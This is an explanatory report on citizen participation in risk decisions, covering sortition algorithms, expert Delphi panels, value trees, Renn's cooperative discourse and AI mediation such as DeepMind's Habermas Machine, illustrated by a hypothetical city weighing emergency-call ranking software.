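Flanigan and colleagues worked out how to meet every quota while making the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. Suppose, for example, that 100 residents of the hypothetical city volunteer for a panel of 20. With no quotas, each would have a 20 per cent chance. Half the city's adults have no degree and half are under 40, so the quotas require exactly ten panel members without a degree and exactly ten under 40. The volunteers include 60 older graduates, 20 young graduates, 15 older non-graduates and only 5 young non-graduates.

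If *x* panel members are young non-graduates, the education quota leaves 10 − *x* seats for older non-graduates, and the age quota leaves 10 − *x* for young graduates. The remaining *x* seats go to older graduates. Any *x* from 0 to 5 meets both quotas. If *x* is 0, the panel consists of ten young graduates and ten older non-graduates, and the other 65 volunteers have no chance of selection. If *x* is 5, each older graduate has a chance of 5/60, or 8.3 per cent, the highest possible for that group.

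Flanigan and colleagues implemented a rule called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it sets *x* at 5. A real pool has far too many possible panels to list, so the software starts with a few valid ones, computes the fairest lottery among them, and keeps adding whichever panel would improve fairness most until no addition helps. In the largest of the ten pools, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the old program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 per cent or less. Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent, against an average of 6.4 per cent.

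The public can also check such a lottery. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers turned Leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could work out her chance of selection by counting the panels that included her.

### Lying, luck and dropping out

In the example, Leximin guarantees all five young non-graduates a seat, so a young graduate who leaves her degree off the form raises her chance of selection from 25 per cent to 100. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, compare Leximin with its opposite, Minimax, which makes the highest chance as low as possible. Minimax gives people the least reason to lie, but in real pools it often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

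A proposed compromise called Goldilocks minimizes the sum of two ratios: the highest chance of selection divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. In the example, young non-graduates usually have the highest chance, *x*/5, and older graduates have the lowest, *x*/60. With an average of 0.2, the sum is *x* + 12/*x*, which is smallest when *x* is about 3.5. On any single panel *x* must be a whole number, but a lottery can mix panels where *x* is 3 with panels where it is 4.

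De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every valid panel the same chance of being chosen. The principle is easy to explain to a councillor: 20 names are drawn from the pool, and the draw is repeated until a panel meets every quota. Repeating the draw this way would take far too long in practice, but their software achieves the same result in 78 of 86 real selection problems. The table shows what each rule would do with the city's pool.

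| Rule | Young non-graduates (5) | Older non-graduates (15) | Young graduates (20) | Older graduates (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 33% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Minimax | 50% | 50% | 38% | 4.2% |
| Goldilocks | 69% | 44% | 33% | 5.8% |
| Equal chance for every valid panel | 81% | 40% | 30% | 6.8% |

No rule gives everyone a chance close to 20 per cent, because the pool is so lopsided. Goldilocks does better in practice than in this example. Baharav and Flanigan found that in most real pools its lowest chance was close to Leximin's and its highest was close to Minimax's. They also proved that, if every combination of traits in the pool is common enough, the gain from lying shrinks as the pool grows. Sending more letters is therefore a fairly cheap way to protect against lying.

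Quotas for separate characteristics do not guarantee the right mix of combinations, and none of these rules fully solves this problem. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but the wrong number of young women. The city's quotas allow a panel with no young non-graduates. De Azevedo and Gölz found that their panels tended to be more varied in such combinations than Leximin panels. Leximin draws on a small collection of panels and may almost always select certain people together.

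Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some of the chosen members do not turn up. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) used data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada to study who drops out. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at much higher rates than others. These are largely the people for whom organisers set quotas. If two of the city's five young non-graduates stayed away from a Leximin panel, the pool would contain no other young non-graduates to replace them. The organisers could seat one older non-graduate and one young graduate instead, but the quotas for young people and non-graduates would each still be one short.

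Organisers usually keep alternates ready, and some recruit an entire second panel. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out, simulate many possible sets of absences, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, their method gave better representation than the usual methods while using fewer alternates. However, they assume that people drop out independently, and a snowstorm or a confusing email could keep many away at once. They also do not account for equal chances of selection.

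In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) address both weaknesses by choosing a panel that should stay representative under the worst pattern of absences within a margin of error. Organisers can set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for each volunteer, but narrowing the gap between them makes the panel less representative after dropouts. Preparing for absences much worse than the real ones also tended to harm representation more than preparing too little.

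### Balanced briefing and the questioning of experts

A fair draw does little good if the company writes the briefing. Conveners therefore usually appoint an advisory committee to oversee what the panel reads and whom it hears. The South Australian Department of the Premier and Cabinet recommends members with no stake in the matter, who write the jury's question, agenda and witness list. Danish committees have sometimes included representatives of stakeholder groups. This gives partisans some influence, but Hendriks reports that groups that help plan a process are more likely to value it. In the emergency-call case, a union official and a company engineer could each read the draft briefing and object to particular sentences before the residents saw it. They would probably find more slanted wording than a neutral editor working alone.

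According to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, a governance committee set the agenda for the French citizens' convention on climate. Its members came from think tanks, unions, business and universities, and two rotating seats were reserved for the citizens themselves. Nineteen experts gave technical advice and six gave legal advice. Three guarantors monitored the process for impartiality and reported after every session.

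Balance in a briefing is hard to define. If a test shows that the software misjudges one whispered call in five, the briefing should state that figure and need not add an opposing one for the sake of symmetry. Whether the city should accept that error rate is a different kind of question, and the residents need to hear from people who disagree about it.

The formats also differ in who chooses the experts. In a planning cell, the commissioning body and the organisers fix the speakers and topics in advance, although in some later projects experts and interest groups settled the topics at a round table. In Denmark, the citizens ask their questions first. Experts with widely different views then answer in writing and in everyday language, as the Context Institute describes. At the conference, the citizens hear the experts in public, withdraw to compare notes, and return with further questions.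 A chairperson makes sure the speakers answer what the citizens asked. Members of longer panels can often request extra experts, which is one reason the meetings are spread over several weeks.

After speaking, the experts and advocates leave the citizens to deliberate. Hendriks found that some of these speakers dislike the role because it takes away influence they are used to having. The company's engineer could explain the error rate to the residents but could not bargain over it.

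Mistakes in this part of the work can have serious consequences. Many people saw a South Australian citizens' jury on nuclear waste as biased, and the Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* notes that nobody has convened another in the state since.

### Volunteers, time and accountability

Critics often object first to the low response rate. If at least 95 of every 100 people who receive the letter decline, the panel may not be a random sample in practice. Quotas can correct the pool's age and education but not traits that nobody has recorded, such as distrust of the council, which may lead residents to throw its letter away. Defenders reply that organisers can pay participants, arrange childcare and set quotas for attitudes as well as demographic traits, as in the Wisconsin example. The city could ask volunteers how they feel about AI in public services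 and choose a panel whose answers match a survey of the whole population. This would help only with the attitudes covered by the questions. Inviting organised stakeholders also leaves gaps, as the scoring of the eight groups showed.

Small panels would be rough samples even if everyone invited accepted. In a simple random sample of 24 people, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 20 percentage points either way, compared with between 6 and 7 for a Deliberative Poll of average size (226 people). A vote of 14 to 10 in a single planning cell therefore gives little idea of how the whole city would vote if its residents were informed. The panel's reasons and proposed conditions may still be good, and the council can judge them on their merits.

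Another objection is that four days are too short to consider a technical risk, and the evidence on this is mixed. At a consensus conference in 1999, fourteen Australians, including an artist, a stockbroker, a tarot reader and a furniture maker, examined the evidence on gene technology in food. They recommended an office to ensure that genetically modified products were labelled, and a licence fee for the companies selling them. The proposals were specific and within a government's power to adopt, though this does not prove that the panel had understood the science. A team of scientists, stakeholders and administrators evaluated West German planning cells on energy policy in the 1980s. The team judged the method suitable where citizens had local or direct experience of the issue, but its members disagreed about using it for regional and national questions. Independent evaluations of planning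 cells are scarce, and much of the praise comes from people who run them.

The best reply to the objection is to divide the work differently. If somebody competent has measured the waits, residents can decide how much longer a few callers may wait so that most wait less, and they do not need to audit the software. They do need enough time to notice when an expert's technical answer contains a value judgement. Larger citizens' assemblies allow much more time, running for almost 19 days over 11 months on average. Dienel at first wanted planning cells to last twelve weeks, but citizens could not spare the time. Money is also a limit. Hendriks put the cost of eight planning cells at 180,000 to 240,000 dollars in 2005, and of one consensus conference at 70,000 to 200,000.

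The hardest objection is that citizens chosen by lot are not accountable, which follows from the same independence that makes them attractive. Voters can remove a councillor, and union members can replace an official who bargained badly. A juror's role ends once the jury has made its recommendation, so she does not have to explain it to anybody if the software later fails and a caller dies.

Defenders answer that the panel only advises, while the elected council decides and remains answerable to voters. This answer is convincing only if the council responds in public. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, tells sponsors of citizens' juries to follow the recommendations or explain why not, and German governments that commission planning cells now have to report back to the members a year later, according to the podcast Facilitating Public Deliberation (2020). In Ireland, 99 citizens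 met to discuss biodiversity loss in 2022 and 2023. Their chair, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026), describes in *Reflections from the Chair* how a cross-party parliamentary committee endorsed all their recommendations and the government then published a formal response supporting all but ten.

Organisers are harder to hold to account than governments because few voters know their names, even though they write the question and run the sessions. In New Jersey in the late 1980s, citizens in a planning cell project on sewage sludge came to distrust the outside body in charge. They rejected its organisers and facilitators, wrote their own report and gave it to the agency that had commissioned the project.

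## The view that experts, stakeholders and citizens should work in sequence

The New Jersey sludge project was the first American trial of a German method in which citizens do only part of the work. Its designers think that a risk decision raises several kinds of question and no single group can answer them all well. In the emergency-call case, people who can test the software should find out how often it misjudges a whispered call. The people who stand to gain or lose should discuss how much the city ought to spend to guard against errors nobody has yet seen. Ordinary residents should judge whether a shorter average wait justifies longer waits for a few callers.

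Public meetings often go badly because officials answer one kind of question while the audience is asking another. *The Challenge of Integrating Deliberation and Expertise* (Renn, 2003) describes a hearing about a proposed waste incinerator in Lancaster, Massachusetts. For two hours, officials explained why the town needed the plant and how much pollution it could legally emit, and scientists testified that the risk was acceptable. Residents then asked whether they could still eat the vegetables from their gardens, and whether a contract to supply 2,000 tons of trash a year would stop them from starting a recycling programme. They were still angry almost an hour after the hearing was due to end. A better estimate of emissions might have helped with the question about vegetables, but not the one about the contract.

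### Analysis and deliberation

The best-known American statement of this view is *Understanding Risk* (1996), by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee distinguishes deliberation from analysis, which uses rigorous and repeatable methods to answer factual questions. It wants every serious risk decision to combine the two in an "analytic-deliberative process". Participants deliberate about what the analysts should study and what the findings mean for the decision. The findings then make their deliberation better informed.

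The committee complains that agencies often do careful science on the wrong question. In 1994 the EPA finished a reassessment of the health risks of dioxin, which cost 6 million dollars and drew on research worth an estimated 1 billion dollars. Scientists continued to dispute how cancer risk rises with dose. But even if they had agreed, that would have settled little for a town facing a new incinerator, because incinerators emit many other chemicals and can cause harms other than cancer. The town's residents might care more about whether it is fair to put another toxic site in a place that already has several.

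Some questions would remain even if the science were perfect. The committee asks whether a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is 0.3 in both cases, so comparing those numbers doesn't show which is better. The reason, according to *Kommunikation und Beteiligung im Bereich Gewässermanagement und Hochwasserschutz*, a German article on water management and flood protection, is that every political decision combines knowledge about causes with preferences about means and ends. Scientific method can at least partly separate true claims about causes from false ones, but general rules for judging what is desirable are much harder to find.

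A negotiation over drinking water shows how the two activities can work together. Chlorine kills microbes in water but leaves by-products that may be harmful. In 1992 the EPA invited the interested parties to negotiate limits on these by-products. A technical committee analysed the risks for the negotiators, who soon found that nobody knew enough about the quality of untreated water in different regions. They proposed a provisional limit and a second rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and agreed to reconsider the limit a few years later. The negotiators might not have noticed the gap without scientists, who might have put off setting a limit until they had more data if they had worked alone.

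### Four kinds of discourse

Renn turned the distinction between questions into a scheme for choosing participants and meeting formats. He calls each type of structured discussion a "discourse" and matches it to the main difficulty the risk poses.

| Main difficulty | Discourse | Question | Participants | Typical formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a "linear" risk) | Instrumental | What is the cheapest way to reach the required level of safety? | Agency staff, and stakeholders with useful know-how | Cost-benefit analysis, routine enforcement |
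| Complexity | Epistemic | What causes what, and how sure is anyone? | Scientists and other people with relevant knowledge | Expert hearings, expert committees, group Delphi |
| Uncertainty | Reflective | How much precaution is enough? | Affected stakeholders and public interest groups, informed by experts | Round tables, mediation, negotiated rule-making |
| Ambiguity | Participatory | What do the effects mean, and what future do people want? | The wider public as well | Citizen panels, consensus conferences |

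The epistemic discourse is open to more than scientists. An experienced call-taker, for example, can contribute knowledge about frightened callers that no engineer has measured. Under Renn's scheme, however, she must leave any argument that the city should reject the software to a later discussion.

Renn places round tables under the reflective discourse because their members can say which trade-offs they would accept between risk and the cost of precaution. Science cannot determine how large a safety margin the city should pay for when nobody knows how the software would handle a rare emergency. A round table brings together the people who would suffer the harm and those who would pay for the precaution. Over several meetings they can examine one another's claims, which would be hard to do at a single hearing.

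A round table is less suited to ambiguity, because the question of whether a machine should influence the order of calls at all concerns every resident. If the dispute is already heated, the members will struggle to get anyone else to accept their agreement.

*Participatory versus analytic approaches for understanding risk perceptions* (2023), a comparison of three European risk agencies, gives a reason for stakeholders and randomly chosen citizens to meet separately. Stakeholders meet to find a solution that suits their shared interests, whereas a citizen panel is supposed to explore alternatives for society as a whole. A joint meeting might save time, but it may obscure this difference. Because the call-ranking system is complex, uncertain and ambiguous, Renn would have the city use at least one format of each kind, in a planned order.

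### The group Delphi

Renn and his colleagues adapted the Delphi survey for the experts' part of the work. In an ordinary Delphi, organisers send experts a questionnaire, show everyone the anonymous results, and repeat this until the answers stop changing, which may take several months. Their group Delphi, described in *Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993), gathers the experts in one place and takes a day or two.

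Suppose the city invites twelve people who know about speech recognition, emergency medicine or call-taking, and who disagree about the software. For one item on the questionnaire, they estimate how many of every 100 urgent whispered calls the system would place too low in the queue.

In the first round, the organisers divide the experts at random into four groups of three. Each group tries to agree on a number, but members who disagree can record a minority vote. The groups answer 8, 10, 11 and 30. In the plenary session that follows, the group furthest from the median, here the one that answered 30, has to defend its answer. Its members explain that the company tested its software on recordings from quiet rooms, but people who whisper to a call-taker often have a television or an argument in the background.

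For the second round the organisers reshuffle the experts so that nobody sits with a former partner. Three of the four new groups contain somebody who argued for 30. The answers are 15, 17, 19 and 24, and the group that said 24 has to explain its answer. After a third round the answers are 16, 18, 19 and 21. Nobody has a new argument, so the organisers stop and report a range of 16 to 21 and the reasons for it. They send the results to all the experts in case anyone wants to reconsider, and may ask outsiders to review the results.

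Averaging the four original answers would have given about 15, not far from the final range, but would have left the flaw in the company's test unnoticed. The experts also do not have to agree. If half had stayed at 10 and the others at 30, the organisers would have reported both positions and the argument for each.

Working this quickly means giving up anonymity. A call-taker may hesitate to contradict a professor to her face, and the experts may converge late in the afternoon partly because they are tired. Renn, Webler and Johnson (1991), in *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, accept the loss of anonymity because people who argue face to face can clear up ambiguities at once. They also concede that the result shows only what one panel thought on one day.

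The New Jersey organisers held such a meeting after reading transcripts of public hearings and interviewing local officials and likely stakeholders. The state's environment department wanted conditions for a permit that would let Rutgers University spread sewage sludge on a research farm. Nine experts met in October 1988 and agreed that the state's rules were more than strict enough for every contaminant except lead. Renn, Webler and colleagues report that the experts expected the farm's neighbours to complain about smell, traffic and groundwater, but the neighbours worried more that people would come to see their farming community as a waste dump and that pollutants would damage the land in the long run.

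### Value trees

A value tree is a hierarchy of what a stakeholder group cares about, with general values at the top and measurable criteria at the bottom. An analyst builds it by interviewing several representatives of the group about what a good decision would achieve, then redraws it until the group is satisfied. For the association of people with speech impairments, "fairness" might lead down to "equal access to help", and then to the difference in average wait between its members and other callers.

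The analyst then merges the trees of all the groups into one, and each group checks the result. No group can delete another's criterion, but any group can give it a weight of zero in its own evaluation. If the company lists protecting its trade secrets, for example, the union can set that criterion to zero, but it stays in the tree for everyone else. The groups can therefore agree on a complete list before they agree on what matters most. The list may be long, as in a West German study of energy policy in the 1980s, where 13 stakeholder groups produced 141 criteria.

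The emergency-call case shows how such a tree can be useful. Suppose the city can spend the same amount of money on a trial of the software or on more call-takers. Three groups judge the two options by three criteria. Each option receives a score on each criterion from 0, the worst plausible outcome, to 10, the best. Each group divides 100 per cent among the criteria according to how much they matter to it.

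| | Shorter waits for life-threatening calls | Equal waits for all groups of callers | Call-takers' control over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score:* software trial | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| *Score:* more call-takers | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| *Weight:* heart patients' association | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| *Weight:* association of people with speech impairments | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| *Weight:* call-takers' union | 30% | 20% | 50% |

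To find a group's total for an option, the analyst multiplies each score by the group's weight for that criterion and adds the results. For the heart patients, the software calculates 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 7.0.

| Group | Software trial | More call-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients' association | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Association of people with speech impairments | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Call-takers' union | 5.0 | 6.9 |

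The heart patients prefer the software, and the other two groups prefer more staff. Since all three used the same scores, they disagree only about weights. But the company objects that its software deserves a 7 for equal waits, not a 3. This is a dispute about facts, and the analyst can work out whether it matters.

If the software scored 7 for equal waits, its total for the people with speech impairments would rise from 4.6 to 7.0, and they would switch to preferring it, as they would at any score above about 6.2. No score for equal waits would win over the union, because even a 10 would bring the software's total only to 6.4 on the union's weights. The heart patients would choose the software even if it scored zero. The city therefore has good reason to ask experts to determine this score, since it could change one group's preference.

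Changing the option itself might do that. If call-takers could overrule the ranking freely, and this raised the software's score for control from 4 to 8, its total for the union would be 7.0, just ahead of hiring more staff.

Adding up the weighted scores assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Someone who thinks no caller should ever wait longer because of a stammer would reject that. The weights also mean little unless everyone knows how many seconds separate a 0 from a 10.

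Renn, Webler and colleagues would not let the three groups set these weights in a real decision. Once the association of people with speech impairments understood the formula, it could claim to care only about equal waits. Scoring the options offers similar opportunities, and the researchers think both tasks would tempt stakeholders to work backwards from the option they already favour. They therefore leave the scores to experts and the weights to citizens who have no side to defend.

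### Cooperative discourse

This division of labour became a three-step procedure, which Renn later called cooperative discourse. In the first step, stakeholders build the joint value tree. A research team turns the criteria into indicators, which the stakeholders must approve before measurement begins. In the second, experts estimate how each option would perform on each indicator, usually in a group Delphi. In the third, citizens chosen by lot meet in panels modelled on planning cells. They question the experts and stakeholders as witnesses, weight the criteria and recommend an option. The body that commissioned the process can suggest options and give evidence but cannot vote.

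The citizens use weighted sums only as an aid. The organisers calculate which option scores highest under a participant's own weights and compare it with her overall judgement. If the two differ, they ask her why. She may realise that she cares about something missing from the tree, or she may change her mind, but her overall judgement is what counts in either case.

The West German energy study followed all three steps. The federal research ministry wanted to know which of four energy scenarios citizens would prefer once they were informed. The 13 stakeholder groups first supplied their criteria, about 30 experts then assessed the scenarios, and finally 24 panels of about 25 citizens each considered the results for four days. All the panels rejected the scenario with a high energy supply. They regarded nuclear power as undesirable but necessary for the time being, and they wanted stricter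 environmental rules for fossil fuels even if energy became more expensive.

A later case in the northern Black Forest is a more interesting test because some of the people involved stood to get a waste plant near their homes. A new German law set standards for waste sent to landfill after 2005 that, in practice, only incineration could meet. Three counties and the city of Pforzheim decided to look for a joint solution. *Implementing Structured Participation for Regional Level Waste Management Planning* (Schneider, Oppermann and Renn, 1998) describes what followed.

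Representatives of 16 stakeholder groups first worked out how much waste the region would produce, and then which technologies should treat it. The region's politicians chose one incinerator and two plants for mechanical and biological treatment. Engineers identified 16 communities as possible sites. About 200 randomly selected residents of these communities formed ten panels, each with the same number of members from every community. Four panels ranked sites for the incinerator and six ranked sites for the other plants.

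The consulting engineers compared the sites in pairs. The organisers avoided this method in the panels because it would have set neighbouring villages against each other. Instead, the citizens built their own value trees, weighted the criteria and judged all the sites together. Each panel reached a unanimous ranking and elected three delegates, and the delegates combined the ten rankings into one recommendation.

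The citizens proposed a small, modern incinerator in the middle of the region's most populous town. They wanted its residents to have a visible reminder to produce less waste, and thought the politicians who worked nearby would make sure the plant met environmental standards. Some panel members endorsed a site in their own community. Renn and Schweizer cite the case as an example of "tolerated consensus", in which people who may lose by a decision recognise that it serves the common good and do not veto it.

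The project also departed from the model. The organisers dropped the group Delphi for lack of time, and found that study trips and conversations with experts informed people best. Some stakeholder groups did not come regularly, and the delegates needed more time to combine the rankings than the organisers had allowed. More seriously, the local parliaments had still not made the final decision on the sites when Schneider and colleagues published their account in 1998. The case is good evidence that citizens can agree on an unpleasant choice, but it does not show that their agreement determines the final decision. The account also comes from people who helped run the project.

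### Values in the experts' work

The sequence depends on separating facts from values, and critics doubt that anyone can do this cleanly. The National Academies committee itself wrote that judgements pervade any understanding of risk. Its examples include studies of drunk driving that focus on the driver and so draw attention away from the design of cars and roads, which matters just as much. Even an ordinary statistical test can favour one side, because if researchers presume that an activity is safe until they find significant evidence of harm, the people who want to restrict it carry the burden of proof.

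In the city's group Delphi, somebody has to define what counts as placing a call "too low" in the queue. If the experts ignore delays of less than thirty seconds, the software will look better, even though a delay that short can matter to someone who is choking. Somebody also has to choose the recordings for the test. These look like technical choices, and the experts might make them before any citizens arrive.

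For this reason the committee rejects a strict order of steps. It wants the interested parties to take part throughout, and analysis and deliberation to be continually revised in light of each other. When the Florida Power Corporation was looking for a power station site, for instance, its consultants and advisers went through five rounds. After each round, the company's staff and an outside advisory group told the consultants which criteria to use next and how to weight them. The public had little part in this, but the example shows that an analysis can change direction while under way.

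Renn, Webler and colleagues reply that their procedure is less rigid than it looks, because each group leads one step but has some part in the others. Stakeholders can tell the experts which effects they expect, and citizens can question the experts' estimates, change the options and add criteria, although they cannot delete any. Opposing groups of experts present their own cases to the panels, so nobody has to rely on a neutral summary.

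This answers part of the criticism. A citizen who hears two experts disagree about the thirty-second limit may well notice that the limit involves a value judgement. But if she adds a criterion on the third day, such as whether callers know that a machine is ranking them, no expert will have estimated how the options perform on it. The city could fix this by holding a short citizen meeting before the experts begin, or by reconvening the experts afterwards. Either change would lengthen the sequence and bring it closer to the committee's version.

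### Who decides what kind of risk it is

Somebody also has to classify the risk before choosing a discourse, and the classification affects who has influence. The company would probably describe the call-ranking system as complex, since experts would then judge it mainly on accuracy. The union might call it ambiguous, because a wide range of people could then debate whether the city should have such a system at all.

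Renn, Webler and Johnson (1991) distinguish conflicts about facts, about institutions' competence, and about values and ways of life. They find that agencies tend to present conflicts about values as conflicts about competence or facts, because agencies are most comfortable with technical evidence. Citizens then have to express moral objections as technical ones, and officials who see that the technical arguments are weak conclude that the public is irrational.

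The National Academies committee doubts that risk decisions, which vary greatly, can be sorted into a few simple types, each with its own standard procedure. It recommends an approach closer to a doctor's diagnosis, in which the responsible agency forms a provisional view of the hazard, the decision and the people affected, discusses it with scientists and the parties, and revises it as the work goes on.

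Renn responds by opening the design of the process to discussion too. In a "design discourse" at the start, regulators, experts and stakeholders frame the problem together, judge which difficulties it involves, and decide which formats to use in which order. An oversight committee of policymakers, major stakeholders and moral authorities, such as religious leaders, supervises the whole sequence. It examines the questions and briefing material before the citizens see them, and writes the final interpretation of the results. Some people may also take part in every stage to keep the process consistent. The organisers evaluate each stage while there is still time to correct the next.

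In the city, such a committee could stop the council from treating the call-ranking system as a purely technical matter. It would protect less reliably against the council's other preferences, because the council would probably appoint it. A committee that writes the final interpretation also has considerable power over what the citizens seem to have recommended.

The residents in New Jersey took over the process partly because they had no say in its design. The organisers had planned two separate panels, one for local stakeholders and one for randomly selected citizens and people living near the farm, but these merged during the first weekend. The residents' report rejected the sludge project, and Rutgers withdrew its proposal. Renn, Webler and colleagues concluded that organisers should meet the participants two weeks beforehand to discuss the agenda and the material. This would probably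 have reduced the mistrust, though not the neighbours' opposition to the sludge.

Stakeholders may resist the design as well, because it takes the final recommendation away from them. According to the same authors, most opposition to the model comes from stakeholder groups. These groups are likely to accept it only if they have reached a stalemate, expect the citizens to take their side, face an agency strong enough to impose it, or fear losing public support if they refuse. In the emergency-call case, a long strike might produce such a stalemate.

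The paper advises against citizen panels where a risk falls mainly on one group, because other people will not regard randomly selected citizens as legitimate negotiators for that group. This limit on its own method is awkward for the city. Any resident might need an ambulance, but people who stammer or have to whisper bear most of the danger of a misjudged call. Renn's sequence lets them influence the criteria in the first step, but in the third they would depend on the sympathy of residents who can speak freely.

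### The cost in time

A long sequence can take years. The energy study took three years, and the Black Forest process, which began in 1994, had produced no final decision four years later. A landfill site changes little in that time, but the company would probably have replaced its call-ranking software more than once.

The National Academies committee replies that a broad process can also save time. It blames many long delays, including those over radioactive waste, on analyses that left out what people were worried about, so that opponents attacked the figures in court when their real concern was something else. It also wants agencies to match the effort to the decision. For thousands of routine permits, an agency could hold one broad discussion to design a standard procedure, then review that procedure from time to time. The city could likewise agree once on which software updates would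 require a new test.

This view is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The National Academies committee admits that many of its examples had no careful evaluation, and that nobody has clearly defined success for the parts of such a process. Careful preparation also does not protect a result from later politics. The wider political system overturned the conclusions of both the drinking-water negotiation and a Californian project that had used broad participation to rank environmental risks.

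Renn would shorten the sequence where possible. For example, a complex and uncertain risk that causes little controversy would need experts and a round table, but no citizen panel. For disputes that need every stage, the Black Forest organisers thought ten parallel panels were too many for a standard procedure. They also thought a project of that size would be unlikely without research money, which had paid for part of theirs, and asked researchers to develop smaller versions.

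## The view that AI should mediate and summarise

The Black Forest process took years and gave only about 200 residents a seat on its panels. Supporters of AI mediation think software could make such a process much faster and open it to nearly everyone. In the hypothetical city, the council would invite every adult to write a paragraph about the call-ranking system. An LLM would draft statements that as many residents as possible could accept, and the residents would criticise and vote on the drafts. Other software would condense thousands of comments, or recordings of a hundred meetings, into a few pages for the council.

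A summary should report what people said, including their disagreements, whereas a mediator's draft proposes a position they might all accept, which perhaps nobody has stated yet. An LLM can write either, and a councillor may not be able to tell from the text which one she is reading.

### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, the inventor of the Deliberative Poll, argues that political equality, mass participation and real deliberation are hard to achieve together, and calls this a trilemma. A referendum offers equality and mass participation, but voters need not have discussed the issue with anyone. An online forum lets anybody join the argument, but organised groups and people with time to spare can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll gives participants an equal voice and time to think, but it includes only a few hundred people.

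If 1,000 residents each spoke for three minutes, a meeting would last 50 hours. If they each wrote 100 words instead, the result would be about as long as a novel, and a mediator could read it in a day. But she could not keep a thousand opinions in mind while drafting, or check each new draft against all of them.

An LLM can process all the participants' opinions at once and produce a draft in seconds. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that each additional participant therefore adds only a computing cost, and that the price of computing for a task of given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. They also think AI can improve the deliberation itself. In an experiment by Enríquez, an LLM prompted people to spell out the arguments for their own view, without giving them new information. The participants' positions became less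 extreme, apparently because they had thought more about other perspectives.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, illustrate the need for speed with the American system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics thought the rules might discriminate against older patients and ignore medical urgency. Developing a new formula took 20 years and many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and advocates. The formula, which weighs ten factors, won wide praise. AI mediation could have shortened only the time spent collecting and reconciling opinions, and other factors presumably contributed to the delay.

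AI also saves time only for the mediator. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A city could use AI to process a paragraph from each of its half a million residents, but it could not make many of them read the reply. *Habermolt* proposes letting AI delegates deliberate for participants.

### How the Habermas Machine works

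The best-studied AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It works with a small group on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members write to the system and never talk to one another.

1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A generative model, which is an LLM with extra training for this task, reads all the paragraphs and writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32.
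3. A second LLM, called a reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on that member's paragraph. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked votes, and shows the members the best few candidates.
5. The members rank these candidates themselves, which decides the group's first statement.
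6. Each member writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first statement to write and select revised candidates.
7. The members rank the revised candidates, then choose between the revised winner and the first one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. It includes a simulated election, in which the system predicts the votes, and a real one. An ordinary chatbot asked to find common ground writes a statement without simulating an election. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

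The reward model was small and already dated, but it had learned from earlier participants' rankings and predicted people's preferences better than a much larger general-purpose LLM of the time. This suggests that a city should test even the newest chatbot on residents' own rankings before assuming it will do the job well.

### A ranking example

Suppose a heart patient, a call-taker and a man who stammers have written to the system about the call-ranking software, and it has produced three candidates:

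- **A:** The city should try the software for a year.
- **B:** The city should try the software for a year, provided that call-takers can overrule it and that any call it cannot interpret goes straight to a person.
- **C:** The city should hire more call-takers before it considers any software.

The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patient | A | B | C |
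| Call-taker | C | B | A |
| Man who stammers | B | C | A |

Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. B beats A by two to one, with the votes of the call-taker and the man who stammers. B also beats C by two to one, with the votes of the heart patient and the man who stammers. B therefore wins, although two of the three members ranked another statement first.

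Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of seven, suppose three members rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, with each chain only as strong as its narrowest win. A reaches C through B with five votes at each step, while C beats A directly with four. A's chain to B is also stronger than B's chain to A, so A wins. In effect, the method drops the narrowest of the three majorities.

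The counting rule is a choice about fairness, and the organisers can change it. An earlier version of the system added up how strongly each member would agree, and a variant used only the most dissatisfied member's level of agreement. Rankings remove the need to compare how strongly different people feel and give people less reason to exaggerate.

No counting rule can correct a wrong prediction. Suppose the man who stammers writes mainly about machines that have failed to understand him, and the reward model predicts that he would rank C above B. C would then beat both rivals by two to one. If the system showed the group only its top candidate, he would never see the statement he would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or other languages. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions,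 but the system in the experiments did not do this.
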